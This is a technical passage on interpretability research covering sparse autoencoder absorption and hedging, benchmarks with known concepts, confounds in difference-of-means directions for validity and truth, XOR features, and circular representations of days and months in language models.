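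In another run, the "child" concept usually implied its "parent" but occurred without it 5% of the time. The parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent was present alone and 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the child always implied the parent but the parent's strength varied. A latent that merges the two concepts can't adjust their strengths separately, so the parent latent supplies a small correction.

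To look for absorption in a language model, they chose a concept with an indisputable correct answer, the first letter of a word. The word "short" always starts with S, just as a dog is always an animal. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. A latent in one layer 3 SAE looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of its detections are correct) with recall (how many true cases it detects), was 0.81. Yet it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter from the state.

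Another latent, which responded to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but its activity was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the state. Switching this latent off hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other. After the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching it off had little effect, so the model was using the S information in this latent even though the main S latent was inactive.

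Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and a single other latent had a dominant effect. It also stops at layer 17 of the model's 26, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later position. First letters are unusual concepts, and these rates may not apply to something like deception.

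### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes latents to mix concepts that occur together. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent, and that 30% of states contain "animal" alone, 10% contain both "animal" and "dog", and the rest contain neither. A latent that points exactly along "animal" misses the "dog" component, for an average squared error of 0.100. Tilting the latent to (0.96, 0.29) slightly increases the error on states with "animal" alone but reduces it on states with both, and the average drops to 0.070. The best single latent is therefore "animal" with some "dog" mixed in, and using it to steer towards "animal" would also add a little "dog".

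In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this kind of mixing in trained SAEs with a single latent. When two concepts occurred independently, the latent matched one, and the baseline included the other at its average strength. When one concept implied the other, the latent mixed the two. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A higher sparsity penalty could remove the mixing when the concepts had only a weak positive correlation, but not when one implied the other. In that case the latent has to be active on dogs anyway, so including some "dog" never makes it active more often.

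Reconstruction error causes this, because capturing a little of a missing concept lowers the error whenever another concept predicts it. A difference of means can also pick up co-occurring concepts, but for a different reason.

Nobody knows Gemma's true concepts, so the team measured hedging there indirectly. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents had moved along the new directions more than along random ones. If an old latent had included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. They found some hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and much more at 4,096 and below. In one case, a new latent responded to code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets and other files.

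Changing the dictionary's size therefore can't fix both hedging and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents that must each rebuild the state without help from latents outside the group. If the animal latent in a small inner group didn't fire on dogs, a dog latent outside the group couldn't make up for it, which discourages absorption. But each inner group is itself a small dictionary, so it hedges. Hedging adds some "dog" to the animal latent's encoder and absorption subtracts it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso made the two errors nearly cancel in a toy example by reducing the inner group's share of the training loss. A similar adjustment improved most scores on Gemma, but they don't expect one setting to work for every concept.

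### Overlap that helps the model

Co-occurrence can affect the model's directions as well as the dictionary's. In the basic toy networks, interference acted as noise, so training spread the directions apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can help when concepts occur together.

If two concepts always occur together, each with weight 1, a network can give both the same direction, with a length of 0.71 instead of 1. The state then has length 1.41, and its dot product with each concept is the correct value of 1. Half of that value comes from the concept itself and half from its partner. Sharing a direction takes one dimension instead of two and halves the total squared length. The shorter lengths matter because many models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. The drawback is that when one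 concept occurs alone, both dot products are 0.5.

The experiment used the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a chunk of text. The network had to compress this list and rebuild it, as in the 2022 toy models, but with realistic co-occurrence. With a 200-dimensional compressed state, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. "December" contributed to the network's reconstruction of "Christmas".

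Prieto and colleagues argue that the same mechanism could explain the clusters of related directions that researchers find in language models. But their network only has to reproduce its input, while a language model has to predict what comes next, so the resemblance doesn't prove a common cause. If Prieto and colleagues are right, part of a dot product with the "Christmas" direction reflects the season, even when the direction is correct.

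### A benchmark with known concepts

Small examples show that these failures are possible but not how much they matter together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger test from 16,384 artificial concepts in a state with 768 dimensions. To generate a state, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number for every concept from a bell curve, with correlations between the numbers, and switches on each concept whose number exceeds its threshold. Common concepts have low thresholds.
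2. It switches off every concept whose parent is off. The hierarchy consists of 128 trees, which together contain 10,880 of the concepts. At most one child of the same parent can be on, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. It gives each remaining concept a random strength, which for a child also depends on the strength of its parent.
4. It multiplies each concept's direction by its strength and adds the results to a fixed baseline.

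A state has 34 active concepts on average, and a typical concept has a cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Additivity and the assumption of one direction per concept therefore hold exactly, but the independence assumption fails in a controlled way.

The benchmark evaluates three things separately. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the state. The mean correlation coefficient measures whether the latents have the right directions, by pairing each latent with a different true concept and averaging the absolute cosines. An F1 score measures whether each latent is active at the right times. Because the mean correlation coefficient ignores signs, a latent pointing exactly opposite to its concept would get a perfect score, as could happen in Bal's experiment. The F1 score would detect this error.

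Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best directions and had the best F1 score, about 0.88, though they reconstructed the states relatively poorly. BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own activity threshold, ranked in the middle with similar results. The SAEs that reconstructed the states best were poor at finding the true concepts. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore give a worse description of the model.

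Linear probes trained with the correct labels had a mean F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because the researchers tuned a separate cutoff for each probe but counted a latent as active whenever it was above zero. Even so, the probes' success means that almost all the information could be read linearly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs, not in the hypothesis that concepts are directions. That is right for their artificial data, which they built so that the hypothesis is true. For a language model, the result shows only that an SAE's failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

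It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from co-occurrence. The dictionaries had a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, which encourages hedging. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are also always too small. Strengthening the random correlations generally improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as expected from hedging, but had no clear effect on the directions. The researchers suspect that the hierarchy and the overlap between directions matter more, and describe hierarchy as an extreme form of correlation.

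### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard SAE computes all the activities at once, which is guaranteed to work only if the directions overlap little. Their alternative uses matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993. It picks the latent with the largest dot product with the state, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Each choice therefore depends on the previous ones, though the state is still represented as a sum of fixed directions.

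They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with dictionaries of 1,000 latents. The matching-pursuit SAE rebuilt the images better than the four standard types. Its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those it used for any single image overlapped less. The latents it selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

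On SynthSAEBench, matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt the states best but found the concepts poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions, which changes how much the directions overlap. With more overlap, every other type of SAE rebuilt the states less well. Matching-pursuit SAEs rebuilt them better, but their latents matched the true concepts less well. The researchers infer that these SAEs used accidental overlaps to reduce the reconstruction error.

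Matching pursuit doesn't prevent absorption either. In the dog example, the state (1, 1) has a dot product of 1 with the animal latent and 1.41 with the merged latent. Matching pursuit picks the merged latent first, and because that latent accounts for the whole state, it never picks the animal latent. Picking latents in sequence helps when directions overlap, but it can't correct a dictionary that contains the wrong directions.

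### Assumptions built into each design

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) examines the encoder's role in this problem. Each latent is active in some region of the space of possible states, and the encoder's design limits the shapes that region can have. A latent can match a concept only if the states containing the concept fill a region with one of those shapes. With a plain ReLU encoder, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, the region also depends on the other latents, since a latent is active only if its reading is among the k highest. An SAE therefore works well only to the extent that the model's concepts fit its design.

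*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs, which represent concepts as directions, with other dictionary methods that represent them as points. An SAE can add any positive amount of each direction. The point-based methods reconstruct a state as a weighted average of the points, so the reconstruction always lies in the region between them.

A passage about dogs usually stays about dogs for many tokens, so the concepts active at one position help predict those at the next. But the SAE objective scores each position separately, so shuffling the positions in the training data would not change it. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), SAEs also implicitly assume that concepts are uncorrelated across time and that every position needs the same number of them. A TopK SAE enforces the second assumption by allowing the first word of a document as many latents as a word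 that depends on pages of context. The paper links the mismatch between these assumptions and real text to feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary splits into several in a larger one.

### Useful latents that are not the model's units

Despite these problems, SAEs can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. A latent with high precision is informative when it is active, even if it misses many cases. To change a model's behaviour, it may be enough to find a group of latents that together have the right effect.

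*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used co-occurrence to find such groups. The researchers ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is" through Gemma-2-2B and linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activities rose and fell together across the prompt. After they removed latents that were active on too many unrelated texts, the linked latents formed separate groups, including one for China and one for capital cities. Switching off the China group and strengthening the Nigeria group made the model answer "Abuja" instead of "Beijing".

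Replacing the country in this way worked in 96% of cases, replacing the question (for example, asking for a language instead of a capital) worked in 93%, and replacing both worked in 90%. For translating words, replacing both the word and the language worked in 64% of cases. For tasks such as giving a verb's past tense or its opposite, replacing both worked in 19%. The groups also captured the concepts more completely than single latents did.

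The labels on individual latents were much less reliable. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a latent whose published description mentioned Spain, and some groups for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Someone searching the dictionary for "Spain" would have missed latents that affected the answer. So the evidence supports using SAEs to find places to intervene, at least on simple factual questions, but it doesn't support treating a list of labelled latents as a list of what the model represents.

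### When a latent is silent

A latent can be inactive even when its concept is present. A more specific latent may have absorbed the concept, as happened with "short". In a TopK SAE, other latents may have used up the limit on active latents. Interference can also hide a concept, as it did with the three colours, even if the dictionary has every direction right. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two concepts with weights of 1.0 and 0.8 mostly cancel, so a third with a weight of only 0.5 gets the highest reading. In the paper's analysis, which leaves out offsets and the sparsity penalty, SAEs are certain to recover every concept only when two concepts are extremely rarely active at once.

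An inactive latent can still be evidence that its concept is absent if a researcher knows how often the latent misses the concept. Suppose 5% of texts involve deception, and a deception latent is active on 80% of those texts and 1% of the others. If the latent is inactive, the probability of deception falls from 5% to about 1%. But absorption makes the misses uneven across kinds of deception. If a latent for price negotiation has absorbed the deception direction, the deceptive texts that the deception latent misses could all be lies about prices. Such lies make up 1% of all texts in this example, and their probability is still about 1% when the deception latent is inactive, so its inactivity provides almost no evidence that they are absent.

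An average recall score would not reveal this gap. A researcher would have to test the latent on examples of each kind of deception that matters and compare it with a probe trained on the same states. If the probe detects the concept where the latent does not activate, the researcher would then check which active latents have a component along the probe's direction, and whether removing that component changes the model's output. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used this method to trace the missing S to the latent for "short".

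## How plausibility and negation change the directions found for validity and truth

Unlike an SAE, a difference of means needs no training, but it also mixes concepts that occur together. The additive formula gives the amount of mixing.

### What the subtraction returns

When the French texts also contained more questions, subtracting the averages returned a mixture of the two directions. In general, it returns

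d = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₘvₘ

Each gap g is a concept's average weight in the positive class minus its average weight in the negative class. The method isolates the target direction only if the gap is zero for every other concept.

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for logical validity. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. In the researcher's dataset, 80% of the valid arguments have plausible conclusions, compared with 30% of the invalid ones. If each concept has weight 1 when present and 0 when absent, the average weights for valid and invalid arguments differ by 1 for validity and by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for plausibility, so d = v_valid + 0.5·v_plausible. Even if the two concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, d has a cosine of 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 with the plausibility direction. Collecting more arguments of the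 same kind makes the estimate of d more precise but doesn't remove the plausibility component.

The problem gets worse if the plausibility direction is computed from the same arguments. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, 73% of the plausible ones are valid, compared with 22% of the implausible ones. The plausibility vector is then v_plausible + 0.51·v_valid, and its cosine with d is 0.80. A researcher seeing this might conclude that the model's representations of the two concepts barely differ, although in this example they are at right angles.

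### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

People often accept an invalid argument because they agree with its conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested for the same bias in ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. The researchers built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one example, the premises are "No dogs are cats" and "No canines are cats", and the conclusion is "Some dogs are canines", which is true but doesn't follow. The set covers all 64 combinations of premise types with ten groups of words. The researchers defined a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world. Half of the conclusions are plausible, and about 42% of the arguments are valid.

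Each model labelled the syllogisms valid or invalid, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B had the following accuracies:

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100% |

When the model answered immediately, a misleading conclusion lowered its accuracy by 39 percentage points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones. The average of the two, 0.35, is the content effect. Across the ten models, this effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 for immediate answers and from −0.01 to 0.15 with reasoning.

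The researchers then computed two difference-of-means vectors at each layer, one for validity from the syllogisms and one for plausibility from a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false. They tested each vector by adding or subtracting it to push against the model's answer. This flipped almost no answers in early layers and almost all of them in late layers. In the layers where more than 75% of answers flipped, the validity and plausibility vectors had a cosine of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two models the paper presents in detail. Vectors for two control tasks (harmful versus harmless requests, and broader versus narrower terms) had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity vector.

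Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could change its judgements of single statements. In nine of the ten models, at least one layer had a transfer rate above 75%. Models whose two vectors were more similar tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the cosine similarity between the vectors went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. The researchers suspect that models learn to associate validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises.

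### Sorting arguments by the model's own answers

The researchers sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, to study what the model treats as valid. But a biased model calls more of the plausible arguments valid, which creates a plausibility gap between the classes. This gap can be calculated from the published accuracies and the size of the test set. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid, a gap of 0.30. Sorting by the correct answers would have given a gap of −0.08.

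If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, a gap of 0.30 produces a cosine of 0.29, a large part of the observed overlap. When the model reasons first, the gap falls to 0.03, but the researchers found no significant difference in similarity between the two ways of prompting. To produce a cosine of 0.5 from a gap of 0.03, the plausibility direction would have to be about 17 times as long as the validity direction. So the choice of classes probably inflates the overlap for immediate answers, but something else causes most of the overlap when the model reasons first.

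The regression has a related weakness, because some of the correlation between similarity and content effect would appear even if the underlying directions were the same in every model. A more biased model has a larger plausibility gap between its predicted classes, which pulls its validity vector towards plausibility. For immediate answers, the gap is about 0.37 in the most biased model and almost zero in the least biased one.

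The remaining overlap might come from a direction for "the answer is positive" that both vectors share. The researchers took both vectors from late layers, just before the model answered, and "valid" and "true" both express approval, so each vector may include this direction. Sorting the data by the model's answers makes the gap along it as large as possible. A shared direction would also explain why each vector can steer the other task, and why the vectors stay similar when reasoning has removed most of the bias. The control tasks don't rule this out, because "harmless" and "broader term" don't express approval in the same sense. A better control would have the model answer with arbitrary letters and swap their meanings halfway through the data.

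The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average state for the plausibility prompts from the average for the validity prompts, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's states at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. This last figure needs checking, because the paper's main table gives the same accuracy for that model with reasoning. The researchers also chose the layer based on its results, which favours the method.

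They interpret the added vector as separating validity from plausibility. But by its formula, the vector contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including wording and length. The vector is also the same for every argument, so if later layers computed the answer from a fixed linear score, adding it would shift every score equally, like moving a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the model would accept more of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, but also more of the invalid ones with plausible conclusions. It is hard to greatly reduce bias this way without losing accuracy, so if the result holds up, the vector probably changed how later layers used the rest of the state.

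### Adding a product term

The additive formula has no way to represent one concept changing the effect of another. The simplest extension adds a term that is present only when both concepts are:

h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₁a₂v₁₂

Suppose each weight is 0 or 1. The difference of means for the first concept is v₁ in texts without the second concept and v₁ + v₁₂ in texts that all contain it. If v₁ is (1, 0) and v₁₂ is (−1, 1), the direction turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1). If v₁₂ is (−2, 0), the direction reverses to (−1, 0). In that case, a balanced mixture of both kinds of text gives a difference of zero, so the method finds no direction, even though either half of the data alone would give a perfect one.

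Balancing the data solves the co-occurrence problem but not the problem of concepts interacting. If the activations include a product term, the balanced average is v₁ + ½v₁₂, which may not match the model's direction in any text.

### Truth and negation

Early attempts to build lie detectors from activations used probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". These probes separated true from false statements well, but failed when the statements contained "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) investigated why in the LLaMA-2 models. They found that in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true depended on both the layer and the type of statement. The directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and lined up in later layers. Statements of the forms "x is larger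 than y" and "x is smaller than y" had opposite directions in this model but a shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted this pattern with a product term. They let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. They then approximated each state as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

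where μ is the average for the topic, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose relation to truth reverses under negation. The direction from false to true is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. The dot product of these two is |t_G|² − |t_P|². It is negative if t_P is longer, zero if the lengths are equal and positive if t_G is longer. The sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw across layers is what this formula gives if t_G starts out shorter than t_P and then outgrows it.

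Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on six topics, using layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. On topics left out of the fitting, t_G ranked nearly all true statements above false ones, with or without negation. The t_P direction did the same for affirmative statements but almost exactly reversed the ranking for negated ones. In role-play scenarios, a detector based on t_G correctly classified 94% of the model's 104 clear-cut lies and truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Two directions also captured most of the truth-related variation when the researchers added German statements and statements containing "and" or "or". They did not test whether changing activations along either direction changes the model's output.

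We can also describe these results without a product term. Marks and Tegmark suggested that models represent a "close association" between words, such as "Beijing" and "China". In simple statements, the words are closely associated if the statement is true and affirmative, or false and negated, which is when τp = +1. So t_P could be the direction of an ordinary concept, association, whose gap is positive in one dataset and negative in the other. The state would then be an additive mixture of truth and association. As some evidence for this, the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to a statement correlated with the statement's truth at 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Whether a state contains an interaction therefore depends partly on which concepts are on the researcher's list. A researcher could test whether t_P stands for association by checking whether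 it also responds to "Beijing, China" in an address, where nothing is asserted or denied.

Training probes on statements together with their negations cancels the association gap, and Marks and Tegmark found that such probes generally transferred better. Their steering results are harder to interpret. They added truth vectors while LLaMA-2-13B judged false Spanish translations, and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (judged like a true statement). A difference-of-means vector from statements about cities scored 0.77, or 0.85 with their negations included. But a vector from text with likely and unlikely endings, unrelated to facts, scored 0.70. All the translation statements were affirmative, so association and truth coincided in the test, whereas steering negated statements would have separated them.

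Newer work has confirmed the dependence on layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes at layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above the true ones, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. High accuracy on one kind of statement therefore doesn't show which layer has the more general direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

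Co-occurrence may also explain why models have a truth direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. In such text, recognising that one statement is false helps predict the next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. A model may therefore have a concept because of regularities in the very context from which a researcher would like to isolate it.

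### Exclusive or

Association is the exclusive or (XOR) of "true" and "negated", meaning that it holds when exactly one of them does. If a model stores two concepts along separate directions, a linear probe can also detect when both are present, or when at least one is, because the four combinations form the corners of a parallelogram and a straight line can cut off any one corner. Detecting the XOR requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other, which no straight line can do, so a linear probe can detect it only if the state also contains something like a product of the two concepts.

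Samuel Marks expected product terms to be rare, but his 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that probes on LLaMA-2-13B could often read the XOR of two concepts, even when the model had no obvious use for it. The effect varies between models. A commenter who tried a similar experiment on another model got over 90% for each concept but at most 75% for their XOR. A probe can reach 75% by detecting whether at least one concept is present, which matches the XOR in three of the four combinations, so that result isn't evidence of a product term.

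The discussion suggested that an XOR with "not" could be useful in itself, because it captures what negation does to a statement, while other XORs might be accidental. If two concepts share neurons or attention heads, the model may compute one slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent.

XORs can make directions extracted from narrow data unreliable on other data. Suppose a researcher collects true and false statements about geography only. In that set, "true" and the XOR of "true" and "geography" always change together, so the difference of means returns v_true + v_xor, up to the sign of v_xor. Outside geography, the XOR changes the other way, so the difference between true and false statements is v_true − v_xor. If the two vectors are perpendicular, v_true has length 1 and v_xor has length 0.4, the gap between the scores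 of true and false statements shrinks from 1.16 on geography to 0.84 on other topics, which may do little harm. If the lengths are equal, the gap on other topics disappears, and if v_xor is longer, false statements there score higher than true ones. Marks pointed out that a reliable direction would require training data that varies in every concept the model represents.

Probes usually transfer better than that, probably because XOR directions tend to be short. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examined a toy network in which a linear readout could recover both a concept and its XOR with another concept, but the XOR required weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, so if the plain concept and the XOR fit the training data equally well, the probe will tend to use the plain concept.

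### Directions that depend on the whole context

A prompt may combine many more concepts than the two in a product term. In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) asked a model the same questions about each of 80 objects, such as "camel", "whale" and "violin". For each question, they sorted the objects by the model's yes or no answers and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last layer. One question asked whether the object is found in the desert, and another whether it is found in the ocean. They also told the model that a man called Bob had ridden a desert animal in Egypt, and asked whether the object could be that animal.

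The cosine between the Bob direction and the desert direction was −0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the prompt mentions the desert, and 0.47 in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the Bob direction still predicted the model's answers well on objects that weren't used to calculate it. LeVi and colleagues conclude that a full context can produce a different direction from that of a concept named in it.

The Llama result is based on eight objects that the model accepted as Bob's animal, and the Gemma result on 13. Noise in averages over so few objects pushes cosines towards zero. The desert and ocean questions also share a sentence pattern that the Bob question lacks, and their directions had a cosine of 0.43 in Llama, although a desert and an ocean have little in common. The Bob prompt asks for an animal that a person can ride, so its direction could also be a sum of the directions for "animal" and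 "rideable", but LeVi and colleagues did not compare it with those. Their results show that naming a concept in a prompt doesn't guarantee that its direction separates the answers, but they don't show that the concepts interact.

### Steering with several directions

Steering experiments typically change one concept at a time. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on sets of 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, while plain prompting beat every other method for steering. Each run steered towards a single concept, so the results don't show whether the effects of two directions add up.

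The country experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer, although it switched groups of SAE latents instead of adding two directions. If replacing the country and replacing the question succeeded independently, both would work together in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases, close to the observed 90%. For simple facts, the two concepts behaved much as the bag-of-concepts assumption requires, but a modest interaction would be hard to detect with success rates this high.

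A test with two directions would first have to correct for their overlap. If two directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, adding one unit of each raises both readings by 1.5 instead of 1. Adding two-thirds of a unit of each corrects this. The researcher would then run the model on the same prompt with neither direction, with each separately and with both. If the change with both differs from the sum of the separate changes, the concepts interact somewhere in the later layers. Log-odds are the best measure of these changes because a probability already at 98% can't rise much further.

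LeVi and colleagues found a related failure of addition with a single concept. They measured how much a question shifted the average state at each layer, then tried to reproduce the final shift without including the question in the prompt. Adding the whole shift once, at the last layer, brought the state closer to its target. In Llama, with the ocean question, adding each layer's share at that layer left the state more than twice as far from the target as no steering. The two methods would have given the same total if later layers had left the earlier additions unchanged, but the later layers responded to them, so the shifts accumulated.

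### Controls for co-occurrence, overlap and interaction

Two vectors can look similar because their concepts occur together in the data, because the model's own directions overlap, or because one concept changes how the model represents the other. A researcher can tell these explanations apart by sorting the texts into four groups, one for each combination of the two concepts being present or absent, and averaging the states in each group. For validity and plausibility, the researcher can then compute one validity vector from arguments with plausible conclusions and another from arguments with implausible ones, so that neither vector includes a difference in plausibility.

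| Cause | Expected result in the four-group test | Effect on a difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | The similarity to plausibility disappears within each group of conclusions | Adds the other concept in proportion to its gap |
| Overlap | The similarity remains, and the two validity vectors agree | None if the gap is zero, but readings of one concept still respond to the other |
| Interaction | The two validity vectors differ | Gives an average that depends on the mixture of texts |

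The syllogism study already has the data for this. Even when the arguments are sorted by Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers, each of the four groups contains at least 55 arguments in the test set alone. Splitting each group at random and comparing the halves would show how much disagreement to expect from noise. This check matters most for small samples, such as the eight objects in the Bob experiment.

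Overlap needs a different correction from co-occurrence. Marks and Tegmark note that if another concept varies independently of truth, its gap is zero and the difference of means gives the correct direction for adding truth to a state. Reading truth accurately may still require a different vector, as reading "cat" did. They obtain this vector by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the state's entries vary together within each class. Binding can also make a probe differ from a steering vector, because a probe may detect a concept in only one role, as the probes for a sentence's subject do in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026).

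Tests on new material can reveal problems that don't show up in the original data. Wu and colleagues' detection test included hard negatives, which are texts that use a word related to the concept but in a different sense. A direction that responds to these texts has probably picked up the related vocabulary. Negated statements can provide a similar test for truth directions.

These controls work only for concepts the researcher thinks of. Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of groups, so a full test of 20 concepts would need more than a million groups. Researchers therefore have to choose a few likely confounders, such as plausibility, negation and the answer the model is about to give.

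## Days of the week and other concepts that do not fit a single direction

The concepts so far have been present or absent, or present to some degree. The day of the week instead takes one of seven values. The bag-of-concepts assumption would give each day its own direction and let the seven weights vary independently. But a single event falls on at most one day, so only eight of the 128 ways to switch seven concepts on or off make sense.

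Seven separate directions also leave out the order of the days. If they are perpendicular and have length 1, any two days are 1.41 apart, so Monday is no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

### Days on a circle

Two directions are enough to represent the order. Let u and w be perpendicular directions of length 1, and number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. Day k then adds this to the state:

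cos(2πk/7)·u + sin(2πk/7)·w

With the seven days spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday, while Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart.

Moving n days ahead is a rotation by n sevenths of a full turn. With θ = 2πn/7, the point (x, y) moves to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). Thursday is three sevenths of a turn from Monday, so five days after Thursday is eight sevenths of a turn from Monday, which is a full turn plus one seventh, or Tuesday. Adding a fixed "next day" vector would not work, because going from Monday to Tuesday changes the state by (−0.38, 0.78), while going from Thursday to Friday changes it by (0, −0.87).

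### How researchers found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a concept really needs more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
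- The feature is a mixture, meaning that one part is constant in some share of cases. Separate directions for dog breeds, with one active at a time, are an example.

If no such split exists, the feature is irreducible. Seven perpendicular day directions would be reducible, because they form a mixture. A continuous circle is irreducible, because its coordinates depend on each other (x² + y² = 1) and a straight line meets it at most at two points.

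Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The first is the minimum information that the two parts share across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with SAEs. Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE tends to cover a circle with many similar latents instead of two that are usually active together. They therefore grouped latents whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the model's states from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days, months and 20th-century years each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th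 and 28th on a combination of the two scores. The researchers could not say why they had found so few interpretable examples, so their search doesn't show how common such features are.

### Do models add days by rotating?

The researchers also tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is":

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
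| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did about as well as random guessing, so a model can have the right geometry without being able to calculate with it.

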